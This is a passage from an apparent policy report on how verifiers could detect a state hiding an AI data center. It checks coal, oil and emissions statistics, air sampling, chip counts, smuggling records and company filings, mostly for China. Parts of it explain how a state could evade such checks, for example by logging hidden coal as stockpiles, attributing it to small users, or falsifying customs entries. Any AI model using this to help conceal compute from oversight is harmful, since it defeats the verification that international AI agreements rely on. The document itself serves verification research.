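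Outsiders can still check a mine's reported output by photographing an open pit or counting coal trains, and by working out the most its equipment could produce. But these methods give only a range for each mine, and that range is probably wider than the amount of missing coal. They are more useful for testing whether a particular mine has a customer that its owner hasn't reported.

Stock changes are even weaker evidence. Suppose a state reports its coal supply honestly but omits the hidden load from its generation figures, and also lowers the amount of coal its power plants report burning so that their efficiency looks normal. Its accounts then contain 4.1 million tonnes of coal with no reported use. The easiest solution is to report that the coal went into storage. Raising the reported stocks at China's main power plants by 2% would cover the whole year's discrepancy.

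Hiding the data center's coal use as an addition to stockpiles gets harder over time. The state has to add another 4.1 million tonnes to its imaginary stockpile each year, so after five years the stockpile would be about 20 million tonnes too large, and a verifier could ask to see it. A verifier should therefore add up stock changes over several years rather than check each year separately. The state could still keep the reported stockpile down by writing off some of the coal as lost or poor in quality, or by moving the false entry to another row.

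### The oil that China didn't import in 2026

China's oil figures for 2026 show how much a balance can depend on stocks that outsiders can't see. In the second quarter, after the fighting disrupted shipments through Hormuz, China cut its oil imports 32% from a year earlier, while its consumption fell only about 9%. Myllyvirta (2026), lead analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, reports these figures in *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* and calculates that a swing from filling stockpiles to emptying them had to cover the remaining 60% of the fall in imports.

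Imports normally supply a little over 70% of China's oil, so losing 32% of them removes about 22% of supply. Consumption fell by 9%. Domestic oil production hardly changed, so the other 13%, or about 60% of the shortfall, had to come from another source.

The Center on Global Energy Policy's *How China Is Managing Lower Oil Imports* reached a similar result using crude oil alone. Net imports fell by 3.5 million barrels a day. Refineries processed 1.6 million fewer, and changes in stocks accounted for the remaining 1.9 million, or 54%. Most of that 1.9 million was oil China would otherwise have stored. It had been adding 1.57 million barrels a day to its stocks in the second quarter of 2025, and a year later it was withdrawing only about 360,000.

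Neither calculation includes a direct measurement of oil stocks. China last revealed the size of its oil inventories in December 2017. The Center on Global Energy Policy took domestic production plus net imports, subtracted what refineries processed, and treated the rest as stock change. Myllyvirta's estimate relies on consumption figures from China's statistics bureau. If the state had secretly burned some of this oil, or had misreported what its refineries processed, the error would have ended up in the stock figure without producing a visible mismatch.

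Outsiders also estimate the stocks directly, but their figures differ quite a bit. The Center on Global Energy Policy's earlier article put China's onshore storage at 1.21 billion barrels in early January 2026. According to EconoTimes' *China’s Seaborne Crude Imports Fell About 5.5 Million Barrels a Day* (2026), the US Energy Information Administration estimated 1.54 billion barrels for the first quarter and a fall of 49 million in the second. The calculation from refinery data implies a fall of about 33 million barrels in the second quarter. The IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) found that China drew 41 million barrels in June alone.

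Some of these figures cover different periods or kinds of storage, so they may not contradict each other. But the gap between 33 million and 49 million barrels shows roughly how precise the estimates are. Burning those 16 million barrels in a power plant would generate around 10 TWh, enough to run a 1 GW data center for more than a year. China generates very little of its power from oil, so this comparison only illustrates scale.

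The oil analyst Rory Johnston said in July that visible stocks had not fallen enough to explain the drop in imports. The halt in stock building explains much of this, because imports fall when storage tanks stop filling, but the level in the tanks stays the same. This explanation holds only if the tanks had been filling as fast as the official figures imply. Michal Meidan, a China energy researcher quoted in The Star's *China’s declining appetite for oil laid bare by Iran war* (2026), said that stock-building had masked the country's real demand.

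Consumption is uncertain too, so a verifier who checked the stock change against it would be comparing two poorly known figures. Chinese petrol use in the first half of 2026 fell by 1% when calculated from official production and trade data, but by between 7% and almost 12% according to Chinese estimates that the Center on Global Energy Policy cites. For diesel, the calculated fall was 13%, about twice the Chinese estimates.

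Even the import comparison needs care, because Troderman (2026), in *China's crude oil imports fell in the second quarter*, also gives a fall of 32%, but from the first quarter of 2026 rather than from a year earlier. Imports had partly recovered by October, to 9.88 million barrels a day, still 13.3% below October 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China's October Crude Oil Imports Rise to Highest Level Since March* (2026). If China refills its stocks in 2027, the official figures will show more oil arriving than the country seems to burn, and a verifier will have to decide whether the excess really went into storage.

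### Two calculations of the same emissions

Countries that report their emissions under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) calculate carbon dioxide from fuel in two ways. In the sectoral approach, they take the coal, oil and gas burned by power plants, factories, vehicles and buildings, multiply each amount by an emission factor, and add up the results.

The reference approach starts with fuel supply and ignores who used it:

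- Apparent consumption = production + imports − exports − fuel for international ships and aircraft − increase in stocks
- Carbon dioxide = (carbon in apparent consumption − carbon kept in products such as plastics) × share of carbon that burns × 44/12

The last number converts the weight of carbon into the weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Paris Agreement's reporting rules, governments compare the two results. In its guidelines, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, treats a gap of 5% or less as normal.

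Comparing the two emissions figures is in effect another way to check the fuel columns of the energy balance. If a state understates the coal its power plants burn but leaves its mining and import figures unchanged, the reference approach will give the higher emissions figure. For one gigawatt of hidden electricity use supplied by coal, the gap would be 6.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. China emits about 12 billion tonnes a year, so a 5% tolerance would allow a gap of 600 million tonnes, as much as nearly 90 hidden gigawatts would emit. The gap disappears if the state also reports a false stock increase or cuts its mining figure by the same amount.

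Both versions are derived from the state's energy statistics, so a lie in those statistics carries over into them. Researchers outside government produce their own inventories, but most of them use the same statistics. *Evaluating China's fossil-fuel CO2 emissions from a comprehensive dataset of nine inventories*, by Han, Zeng and colleagues, traces the data behind nine estimates of China's emissions. Some used UN or IEA statistics, and others used China's national or provincial energy yearbooks. The IEA works largely from figures that governments supply, so for a verifier it is not independent of China's national statistics bureau, although the paper describes the two as independent sources for two of the inventories.

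The nine estimates for 2012 still ranged from 8.0 to 10.7 billion tonnes. Much of the difference came from the teams' assumptions about the carbon in a tonne of raw coal, which varied from 0.491 to 0.746 tonnes. The lower figures are based on samples of Chinese coal, and the highest are the IPCC's default values. Inventories can therefore disagree because of their carbon assumptions even when they all use the same false figure for the amount of coal.

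More recently, Yang, Wu and colleagues compared six inventories in *A Comparative Analysis of China's Anthropogenic CO2 Emissions (2000–2023)* and estimated the uncertainty of the national total at under 5%. For 2023, the highest and lowest estimates were 1.63 billion tonnes apart, equal to the emissions from generating about 235 gigawatts of hidden power. They used the Chinese government's inventory as an independent benchmark. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but it can't show whether the government's coal figures are true. If every team starts with the same understated coal tonnage, their estimates can agree closely and all be too low.

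Myllyvirta's quarterly estimates have a different kind of dependence. To avoid problems with official coal figures, he calculates the coal that power plants burn from their electricity generation and average efficiency. This is sensible when the electricity figures are better than the coal figures. But if a state left a data center's electricity use out of its generation figures, his estimate would also miss the coal burned to supply it and the resulting carbon dioxide. To detect the omission, a verifier would need the official coal figures, despite their problems.

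### How air samples exposed CFC-11

Measurements of gases in the air don't depend on anyone's energy statistics. They have exposed a false production record before, for CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer and was once used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol banned its production, and by 2010 the ban covered developing countries too. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006.

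CFC-11 still leaks from old foam and refrigerators, but scientists expected its atmospheric concentration to keep falling at a steady or increasing rate. It fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, after 2012. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which pointed to a source in the north, and measurements in Hawaii suggested the source was in eastern Asia. They concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

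Their global network couldn't show which country was responsible. Rigby and colleagues did that a year later, in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), using stations in South Korea and Japan that measure air arriving from the Asian mainland. They used a method called an inversion, in which a weather model traces where each sample of air has been and the researchers look for the pattern of emissions that best reproduces the measurements. They found that emissions from eastern mainland China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

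That increase explained at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Researchers could not locate the rest, partly because many regions have no station near enough to detect it. Rigby and colleagues also could not identify individual factories. The best evidence on who used the gas is a 2018 report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, which said that foam companies in several Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11.

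China stepped up inspections and enforcement, and emissions soon fell. By 2019 the global total was about 52,000 tonnes a year, roughly 18,000 lower than shortly before and close to its 2008–2012 level. Emissions from eastern China also fell. The new production began to affect the air around 2013. Scientists published evidence of it about five years later and traced much of it to a region about a year after that.

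A data center could finish many training runs in six years. A verifier who was already looking might take less time, since scientists spent part of the delay ruling out natural explanations for a change nobody expected. But the CFC-11 producers had several disadvantages that a coal-powered data center would not have.

### Why carbon dioxide is harder

Hidden carbon dioxide emissions would be harder to detect than those of CFC-11, which has no natural sources and had almost no legal production. Plants and soils exchange more than ten times as much carbon dioxide with the air each year as fossil fuels release, and the exchange varies with the weather and the season. China also legally emits about 12 billion tonnes a year. Measurements would have to detect an extra 6.9 million tonnes, or 0.06% of the national total.

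The signal in the air is also much smaller than for CFC-11. If 13,000 tonnes of CFC-11 spread evenly through the atmosphere, its concentration would rise by about 0.2%. The carbon dioxide from one hidden gigawatt would raise that gas's concentration by about 0.0009 parts per million in a background of 430, or 0.0002%, a relative increase about a thousand times smaller. The concentration just downwind of a power plant is much higher, but measuring it requires an instrument in the right place.

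Measuring carbon-14 in the air helps distinguish carbon dioxide from fossil fuels from that of other sources. Living things contain a little carbon-14, while fossil fuels are so old that theirs has decayed. Air with unusually little carbon-14 has therefore received carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. *Estimating US fossil fuel CO2 emissions from measurements of 14C in atmospheric CO2* (Basu et al., 2020) used this method to estimate American emissions for 2010 with an uncertainty of about 2%, making it one of the most precise atmospheric estimates for any large country.

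A 2% uncertainty in China's emissions would be about 240 million tonnes of CO2, or the emissions of 35 hidden gigawatts. Getting even that close would probably require regular air samples from many places inside the country, which a hostile government could refuse to allow. Most countries have far fewer measurements than the United States, so their atmospheric estimates are rougher. Carbon-14 measurements could also show only that China had burned more fossil fuel than it reported, not whether a data center or a steelworks was responsible.

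Han and colleagues recommend checking the inventories with physical measurements of carbon dioxide, and Yang and colleagues want more ground stations in the provinces where inventories disagree most. These would be valuable for climate policy, where an error of several percent matters. Air measurements have already helped to test China's energy statistics. Yang and colleagues note that satellite observations have tended to fit provincial figures better than national ones. But the gaps between those figures were many times larger than a gigawatt of electricity use would cause.

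The comparison is more favourable at a single power plant. A 1 GW data center with its own coal plant would emit around 19,000 tonnes of CO2 a day, and satellites can measure plumes from plants of roughly this size or larger. In *Quantifying CO2 emissions from individual power plants from space*, Nassar and colleagues (2017) used NASA's OCO-2 satellite to estimate the emissions of several American plants. Their estimates were within 1% to 17% of the figures the plants reported for the same day. For a plant that emits 20 million tonnes a year, a 17% error equals the emissions from about half a gigawatt of coal power.

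That might be good enough to show that a plant reported as idle was running. It is less useful for a plant that is running legitimately, because the satellite passes overhead only occasionally, needs clear skies, and measures emissions over a few hours at most. The operator could attribute a high reading to high demand that day. To find a steady excess, the verifier would need many passes and the plant's hourly output for each.

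A data center connected to the public grid may not raise any one plant's emissions enough to measure. Yang and colleagues describe a database of Chinese coal power that covers more than 7,600 generating units. If the extra 6.9 million tonnes were spread evenly among them, each would emit about 900 tonnes more a year, an amount a large unit emits in a few hours.

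## Checking equipment trade and company filings

A data center leaves records before it uses any electricity, because its owner has to buy chips, transformers and cooling equipment, and every seller documents the sale. Some of those sellers are abroad, where the state can't order them to change their books. A hidden gigawatt of data center capacity is also easier to spot in chip purchases than in coal use.

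The drawback is that an owner buys equipment once, whereas a power plant needs coal every week. A transformer imported in 2024 produces only one customs entry, so a verifier has to add up purchases over several years, including years before any agreement existed. Those old entries are at least hard to falsify, since foreign governments and trade-data companies probably already hold copies.

### What one gigawatt requires

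The table uses China as the example. Apart from the chips and transformers, the quantities are rough estimates based on typical unit sizes. The last column gives the nearest entry in the Harmonized System, the list of product codes that customs offices use worldwide.

| Item | Needed for 1 GW | Main suppliers | Can China make it? | Customs code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 770,000 H100s | Nvidia and a few other designers | Yes, but weaker chips | 8471.50 and 8473.30, shared with ordinary computers |
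| High-bandwidth memory | 3.9 million stacks | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Not yet in volume | 8542.32, shared with other memory chips |
| Transformers | 1,000 MVA at each voltage step | Many | Yes | 8504.23 for liquid-filled units above 10 MVA |
| Switchgear | Hundreds of cabinets | Many | Yes | 8535 and 8537, shared with factory and grid equipment |
| Gas turbines, for a site with its own power | Two or three of the largest units | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi | Partly | 8411.82 for turbines above 5 MW |
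| Backup diesel generators | About 400 | Many | Yes | 8502.13 for sets above 375 kVA |
| Chillers | 100 to 200 large units | Many | Yes | 8418.69, shared with other cooling equipment |

AI chips and their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are the most useful items to a verifier because so few companies make them. HBM is fast memory that sits in stacks beside the chip, and an H100 has five of these stacks. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. They think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex.

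A verifier can learn very little from tracking transformers and switchgear in China, which has a huge electrical industry. Its grid companies add hundreds of thousands of MVA of transformer capacity every year, and an extra 1,000 MVA ordered from a domestic factory would never pass through customs. A country without such an industry would have to import the large transformers, and 1,000 MVA might be more than it normally buys in a year. The exporting country's customs office would record them under a code that covers little else.

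Gas turbines are easier to trace. Three foreign companies make most of the large ones, and Chinese manufacturers have built theirs mainly under licence. The maker often services a turbine for many years, so it knows where the turbine is and how many hours it has run. Those hours are close to an independent record of the electricity generated. A state could avoid creating this record by using the public grid or by building a coal plant with domestic steam turbines.

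Chillers are ordinary commercial equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs the kind of water-cooled plant that is economic only above 5 to 10 MW, while one with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled units as a hotel or supermarket. Even the large plants are common in big buildings. About 43% of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A sales record is therefore unlikely to raise suspicion unless the verifier knows that the chillers went to an unusually small building.

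### Customs codes and false descriptions

Nvidia classifies its AI servers under customs code 8471.50 and its separate accelerator cards under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware, a technology news site. The site's analysis of Taiwan's exports to Malaysia found that shipments of computer systems grew faster after the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China, but the codes alone could not distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops.

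The price per unit can often distinguish servers from laptops. *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in June 2026 officials seized 72 AI servers worth S$16.71 million, or about S$232,000 each, which is far more than any laptop costs. However, the exporter had declared them as "computer components", and an exporter who lies about the contents can also lie about the price. *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (Fortune, 2026) reports that four months later Malaysia intercepted another shipment of servers, this time declared as electric components.

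If each of the 72 servers held eight H100s, the servers would draw about 0.75 MW in total. Filling a 1 GW data center would take more than 1,300 shipments of that size. Customs officers will miss many of them, but the smuggler has to succeed repeatedly, and one seizure can lead investigators to earlier shipments.

Mirror statistics, which compare two countries' records of the same trade, can reveal the total even when officers miss individual shipments. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling, although some of it may have an innocent explanation.

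The higher figure came from China, the country receiving the chips. Reselling smuggled AI chips is legal there, so importers had little reason to deceive Chinese customs, and exporters had to deceive only Malaysian and US authorities. A government hiding a data center could tell its own customs office to leave the servers out of its import figures. Both countries would then report low figures, so the mismatch would disappear.

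Equipment shipments can also be suspicious because they are too large for their reported destination. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received at least $2.5 billion of AI servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 MW of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. American prosecutors allege that many of them went on to China. At the same ratio of power to price, equipment worth the $3.2 billion gap in the Malaysian figures would need at least 130 MW.

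### Counting the chips with no known owner

The most useful equipment record is probably a worldwide count of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten take their count from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how many chips the main makers have sold and which companies own them. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to specific companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the companies, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller firms and unknown owners.

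These figures are in H100-equivalents, not physical chips (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

To convert the count into megawatts, a verifier needs to know how much power each H100-equivalent draws, including its share of servers and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kW, and Scher and Thiergart's estimate works out at 1.3 kW. Epoch AI calculates that all the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. Divided among 20.2 million H100-equivalents, that is about 1.5 kW each. The table uses 1.3 kW.

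| Group of chips, to the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Power at 1.3 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 million | 20.4 GW |
| Other owners, some unknown | 3.36 million | 4.4 GW |
| Attributed to China, no company named | 1.12 million | 1.5 GW |
| Untraced in total | 4.5 million | 5.9 GW |

Allowing for the other two conversion factors, the 4.5 million untraced chips would draw between 4.5 and 6.7 GW. If every traced chip is in a data center declared by its owner, all the hidden AI data centers in the world can't use more than 6.7 GW in total, because there are no other chips to put in them. Calculating this limit requires no electricity data from any government.

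Many of the untraced chips have ordinary owners. CoreWeave, an American cloud company that Epoch AI includes in the "other" group, has 850 MW of working data centers, nearly a fifth of that group's estimated power. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips, which would draw 1.0 to 1.5 GW, to remain unaccounted for after further research. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

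The count doesn't show where the chips are. A million of them could be in one secret site, or spread across thousands of university laboratories and small companies that never publish their purchases. Most of the traced chips haven't been located either. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centers, built from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers sites with only 15% of the total. For the other 17 million, at most the owner is known, which doesn't help much if the owner is a state company that would follow orders to hide them.

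Small mistakes can also change the remainder considerably, because it is the difference between two large estimates. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error in its treatment of Oracle's chips that had inflated the "other" group by around a million H100-equivalents. At 1.3 kW per H100-equivalent, the error was as large as a hidden data center drawing about 1.3 GW.

An agreement could make the count more reliable by requiring owners to report their chips. Scher and colleagues' draft would also prohibit more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Under that rule, a large group of chips with no known owner would be grounds for investigation, whatever the electricity figures showed.

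### Smuggled and Chinese-made chips

Smuggling doesn't change the world total of chips, because Nvidia counted them when it sold them, but it does change which country has them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At 1.3 kW each, they would draw about 0.9 GW, with a range of 0.4 to 2.1 GW.

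Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It added up the cases in indictments and news investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each handled, which gave 700,000. The rough agreement is encouraging, but both estimates draw on some of the same chips and news reports. The share of smuggling that is detected is also mostly a guess, and Epoch AI allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.

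Chinese-made chips are a bigger problem for the count because they can raise the true total above 20.2 million. Epoch AI tracks five makers, and only one of them, Huawei, is Chinese. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that nine others, including Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, sold about 204,000 H100-equivalents. At 1.3 kW each, these would add only 270 MW, but the real power use could easily be several times higher because the nine companies sold around 1.2 million physical chips, each much weaker than an H100.

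Measuring Nvidia's H20 chips in H100-equivalents also understates their electricity use. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which were designed to comply with American export rules. They count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, which converts to 0.3 GW. But an H20 draws more than half as much power as an H100, so 1 GW is a better estimate. A verifier estimating electricity use should count physical chips and use each model's power rating, and use H100-equivalents to judge what an AI developer could do with the chips.

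China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including official, smuggled and uncounted domestic chips. They would draw 2.6 GW at the standard rate, and perhaps 5 GW after allowing for weaker chips. China could therefore hardly have been hiding 10 GW of AI chips, even though that load would be only 0.8% of its electricity use. The chip count puts a tighter limit on what China could hide than any of its fuel records do.

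That limit will probably loosen as China makes more of its own chips, because the verifier would have no foreign seller to ask about them. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that a new US export rule could allow up to a million chips into China, about four times what the country could make itself that year measured by computing power. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200s have reached mainland China since the United States approved sales in December 2025. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reported that the two companies were set to dominate China's AI server market. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect domestic chips to take nearly all of it.

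Memory could partly fill the gap, because even a Chinese AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron reported every sale, a verifier could use a country's HBM purchases to estimate how many AI chips it had built. But these reports may already miss some of the supply. According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume, but Huawei is shipping its own HBM without naming the source. It might come from old stockpiles, smuggling or a Chinese factory that is further along than outsiders think.

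### What companies report

Publicly traded companies have to publish accounts, and many also publish physical quantities. Huaneng Power International, one of China's largest power producers, reports its electricity output and the coal it uses per kWh, so a verifier can calculate how much coal it burned and compare that with its fuel bill. China Shenhua, a coal miner that also owns power plants, publishes monthly coal output and sales. Data center operators such as GDS and VNET report their capacity and costs. Foreign equipment makers, including Nvidia and the three HBM producers, report revenue, which a verifier can use to estimate how many chips they sold.

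A state that omits the hidden load from national generation would have to keep the reduced total consistent with these company accounts. Huaneng generates roughly 450 TWh a year, so supplying an extra gigawatt all year (8.76 TWh) would add about 2%. If the company left that electricity out of its accounts, it would also have to explain the fuel it bought and the money it received. The state could instead subtract the 8.76 TWh from the reported output of plants whose owners publish nothing, since the listed companies produce only part of China's electricity and no outsider can check the rest.

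Filings are even less useful for detecting relabelling. If a front company pays for the electricity, the generator's accounts correctly record the sale, but they usually don't include the customer's name or how the customer used the power.

False financial reports can carry severe legal penalties. In the United States, an executive who wilfully certifies one faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. Chinese law allows up to ten years in prison for the most serious false disclosures and fines a company up to 10 million yuan. The maximum company fine is about 0.3% of the annual electricity bill for a hidden gigawatt of demand. The fine hardly matters here, because the government that ordered the false figures also controls the prosecutors.

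A foreign stock listing gives the verifier more leverage, but only while the company keeps it. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities kept American inspectors from examining the work of auditors in China. They relented in 2022. That year, Sinopec, PetroChina and three other state-controlled companies announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Any state with a controlling stake can take a company off a foreign exchange, and it can also replace managers who refuse to cooperate.

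Democracies also have legal ways to avoid disclosure. American securities law lets the head of a federal agency, acting under presidential authority, excuse a company from its normal record-keeping duties in matters of national security. A Chinese verifier therefore could not assume that an American utility's accounts included every sale to a secret government site.

Less prominent filings may be more revealing because the people who make them have their own money at stake. A lender that finances servers will want a public record of its claim on them, in case the borrower pledges the same equipment twice. Grunewald describes Chinese financing filings that record who owned and used some banned Nvidia servers in China. According to these filings, an internet alcohol retailer's subsidiary sold the servers to a company that distributes drones, and the AI developer Moonshot AI rents them from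 that company. Moonshot disputes the filings. A state could order lenders to stop registering such deals, but that would expose the lenders to losses and bring more people into the secret.

### Sinopec's sales and China's oil figures

China's oil use fell 9% in the second quarter of 2026, according to official statistics. A verifier can compare that figure with a company's sales. Myllyvirta reports that Sinopec, China's largest refiner, also sold 9% less fuel than a year earlier. Refineries processed 11% less crude, and withdrawals from stocks of refined fuel covered part of the difference.

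Sinopec's sales match official oil use less closely than they seem to. Myllyvirta also reports that the company's sales fell 9% over the whole first half of the year, when official oil use fell only 3%. The sales figures mostly cover petrol, diesel and jet fuel, while national oil use also includes oil that factories turn into chemicals. Output of some chemicals was growing quickly, with ethylene production up 17% in the second quarter. Sinopec's sales support the official account of a large drop in fuel use, but they can't confirm the national total to within a few percent.

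The two sources aren't fully independent either. The Chinese state controls both Sinopec and the statistics bureau. Myllyvirta also uses Sinopec's sales growth to estimate national consumption of transport fuels, so comparing that estimate with Sinopec's sales would be circular.

For AI chips, filings from foreign companies give much tighter estimates. ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents from foreign makers, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. The top of that range is only about 1.4 times the bottom because the sellers are public companies and report their revenue. For smuggled chips, which don't appear in company accounts, the range is 193,500 to 1.345 million, a factor of about seven.

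ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China can also be compared with an official figure. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic and two in 8-bit, so the official figure equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic and 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit. In the 16-bit case, ChinaTalk's total is about 13% higher. That difference is well within ChinaTalk's margin of error, but at 1.3 kW per chip, the extra chips would draw roughly 270 MW.

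### Records the state can't change

A state that falsifies its energy data can't alter the sales ledger of a foreign chip, memory or turbine maker, or the accounts the maker files at home. These records show how much equipment was sold, but the buyer's name may be false. Chip makers often deliver to a company that assembles servers rather than to the final user. They record the sale then, though the chips may pass through several more owners.

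The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI servers, shows how hard it is to track the chips after the first sale. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia checked the data centers at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. Two of the eight operators Nvidia said it had visited told officials they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. A verifier would want its own people to count the chips, since a seller has a commercial reason to conclude that none are missing.

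The state doesn't control foreign customs records either, but its buyers can falsify them without the foreign government's help, as with the servers declared as electric components in Malaysia. Investigators can sometimes work out what was really shipped by combining customs records with other documents. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that studies illicit networks, found diverted AI chips in six months of government records and trade data, and said its findings almost certainly understated the total.

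China can alter almost any record that its own companies produce, including figures for Huawei's chip output, orders for domestic transformers and the accounts of state-owned generators. Equipment records are therefore much more useful for checking some countries than others. A state with no chip or turbine industry would have to buy nearly all the equipment for a hidden data center from foreign suppliers. Iraq was in a similar position, and UN inspectors there got useful evidence from its foreign suppliers. China would need foreign suppliers mainly for advanced chips and memory, and it is working to make both at home.

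## Deciding how large a discrepancy must be before it means something

Two official figures for the same quantity often disagree even when no one is hiding a data center. A verifier has to know how large these ordinary gaps are before treating a gap as suspicious. China is a good place to measure them because its statistics bureau publishes an energy balance for the whole country and another for each province, and the provincial figures should add up to the national ones.

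### The gigatonne gap

In *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2012) calculated China's carbon dioxide emissions from both sets of balances for every year from 1997 to 2010. Their calculations covered 18 types of fuel, measured in physical units, for the nation and for 30 provinces, and included emissions from cement. They applied the same emission factors throughout, so any difference between the two results had to come from the statistics.

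For 2010, the national balance gave 7,693 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the provinces' figures added up to 9,084 million. The difference of 1.4 billion tonnes, or 18%, is about what Japan emitted in a year.

Coal accounted for 71% of the gap between the provincial and national totals. The provinces reported using 3,910 million tonnes of raw coal, while the national figure was 3,163 million. The statistics bureau attributed the gap to regions using different factors to convert fuel into energy units. But as Guan, Liu and colleagues point out, these factors can't explain a gap in tonnes of coal.

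They offer two other explanations, one of which is that small companies keep poor records. Small firms produced 31% of China's coal in 2009, and many had nobody qualified to report energy data. The government had also ordered many small mines to close, but some reopened or moved elsewhere. In the 2009 provincial accounts, coal use exceeded coal supply by 522 million tonnes, or 17%, perhaps largely because the statistics omitted some mines.

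The other explanation is political pressure. Local officials' careers depended on economic growth, so they overstated output and then reported enough energy use to match. The provinces' GDP figures for 2010 added up to 9% more than the national figure. The central government had promised to use 20% less energy per unit of GDP by 2010, which encouraged under-reporting of energy use at the national level. For cement, pig iron and steel, the provincial and national figures differed by only 2% to 3%, so the same statistical system was fairly accurate for some products.

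A verifier should look at which coal users were responsible for the gap. Coal washing and manufacturing each accounted for 37% of the 747 million tonnes, heating for 14%, and power stations for just 2%, or about 15 million tonnes. Power stations are large and relatively few, which probably makes their coal easier to count. A check of power-station coal alone therefore has much less noise than a check of all coal. A state could exploit this by attributing a data center's coal to washing plants or small factories, where an error of four million tonnes would look ordinary.

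### Revisions and the gap today

The gap has also varied over time. It was about 1% in 1997, 10% in 2003, 5% in 2004 and 18% in 2010. *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015), from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), found that revised Chinese data raised coal use between 2000 and 2013 by up to 14%, measured by energy content, but raised coal production by only up to 7%. The Chinese publication didn't explain the changes. Dialogue Earth's *China's coal conundrum* attributes them to a 2013 economic census that covered small businesses better.

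An analyst using the old figures in 2014 could therefore have underestimated China's coal use in some years by more than a tenth. An underestimate is the kind of error that would worry a verifier, but nobody has suggested that hidden electricity use caused this one.

Guan, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment to China's recent emission pattern shifts*, found that the next revision was smaller, raising national coal use for 2014 to 2017 by about 1% to 2%. They take this as a sign that the statistics are improving. But the provinces' combined emissions for 2019 were still 10.88 billion tonnes, 11.1% more than the national figure of 9.80 billion, and raw coal accounted for about three quarters of the difference. For 2020, *City-level building operation and end-use carbon emissions dataset from China for 2015–2020* gives coal use of 4,049 million tonnes nationally and 4,640 million for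 the provinces combined, a gap of 14.6%.

### Gaps in the electricity figures

Electricity figures should be better than coal figures because utilities meter nearly everything they sell. In countries with good metering, the statistical difference in the electricity column is usually under 1% of supply, and it was 0.15% in the UN's example of a small country.

China's electricity totals for 2025 don't match that well. The statistics bureau reported 10,575 TWh of generation, and official consumption was 10,368 TWh. Chinese consumption figures already include grid losses and the power plants' own use, and the country exports little electricity, so the two totals should be nearly equal. They differ by 207 TWh, or 2% of generation. Differences in coverage may well explain the gap, but a verifier would have to confirm that.

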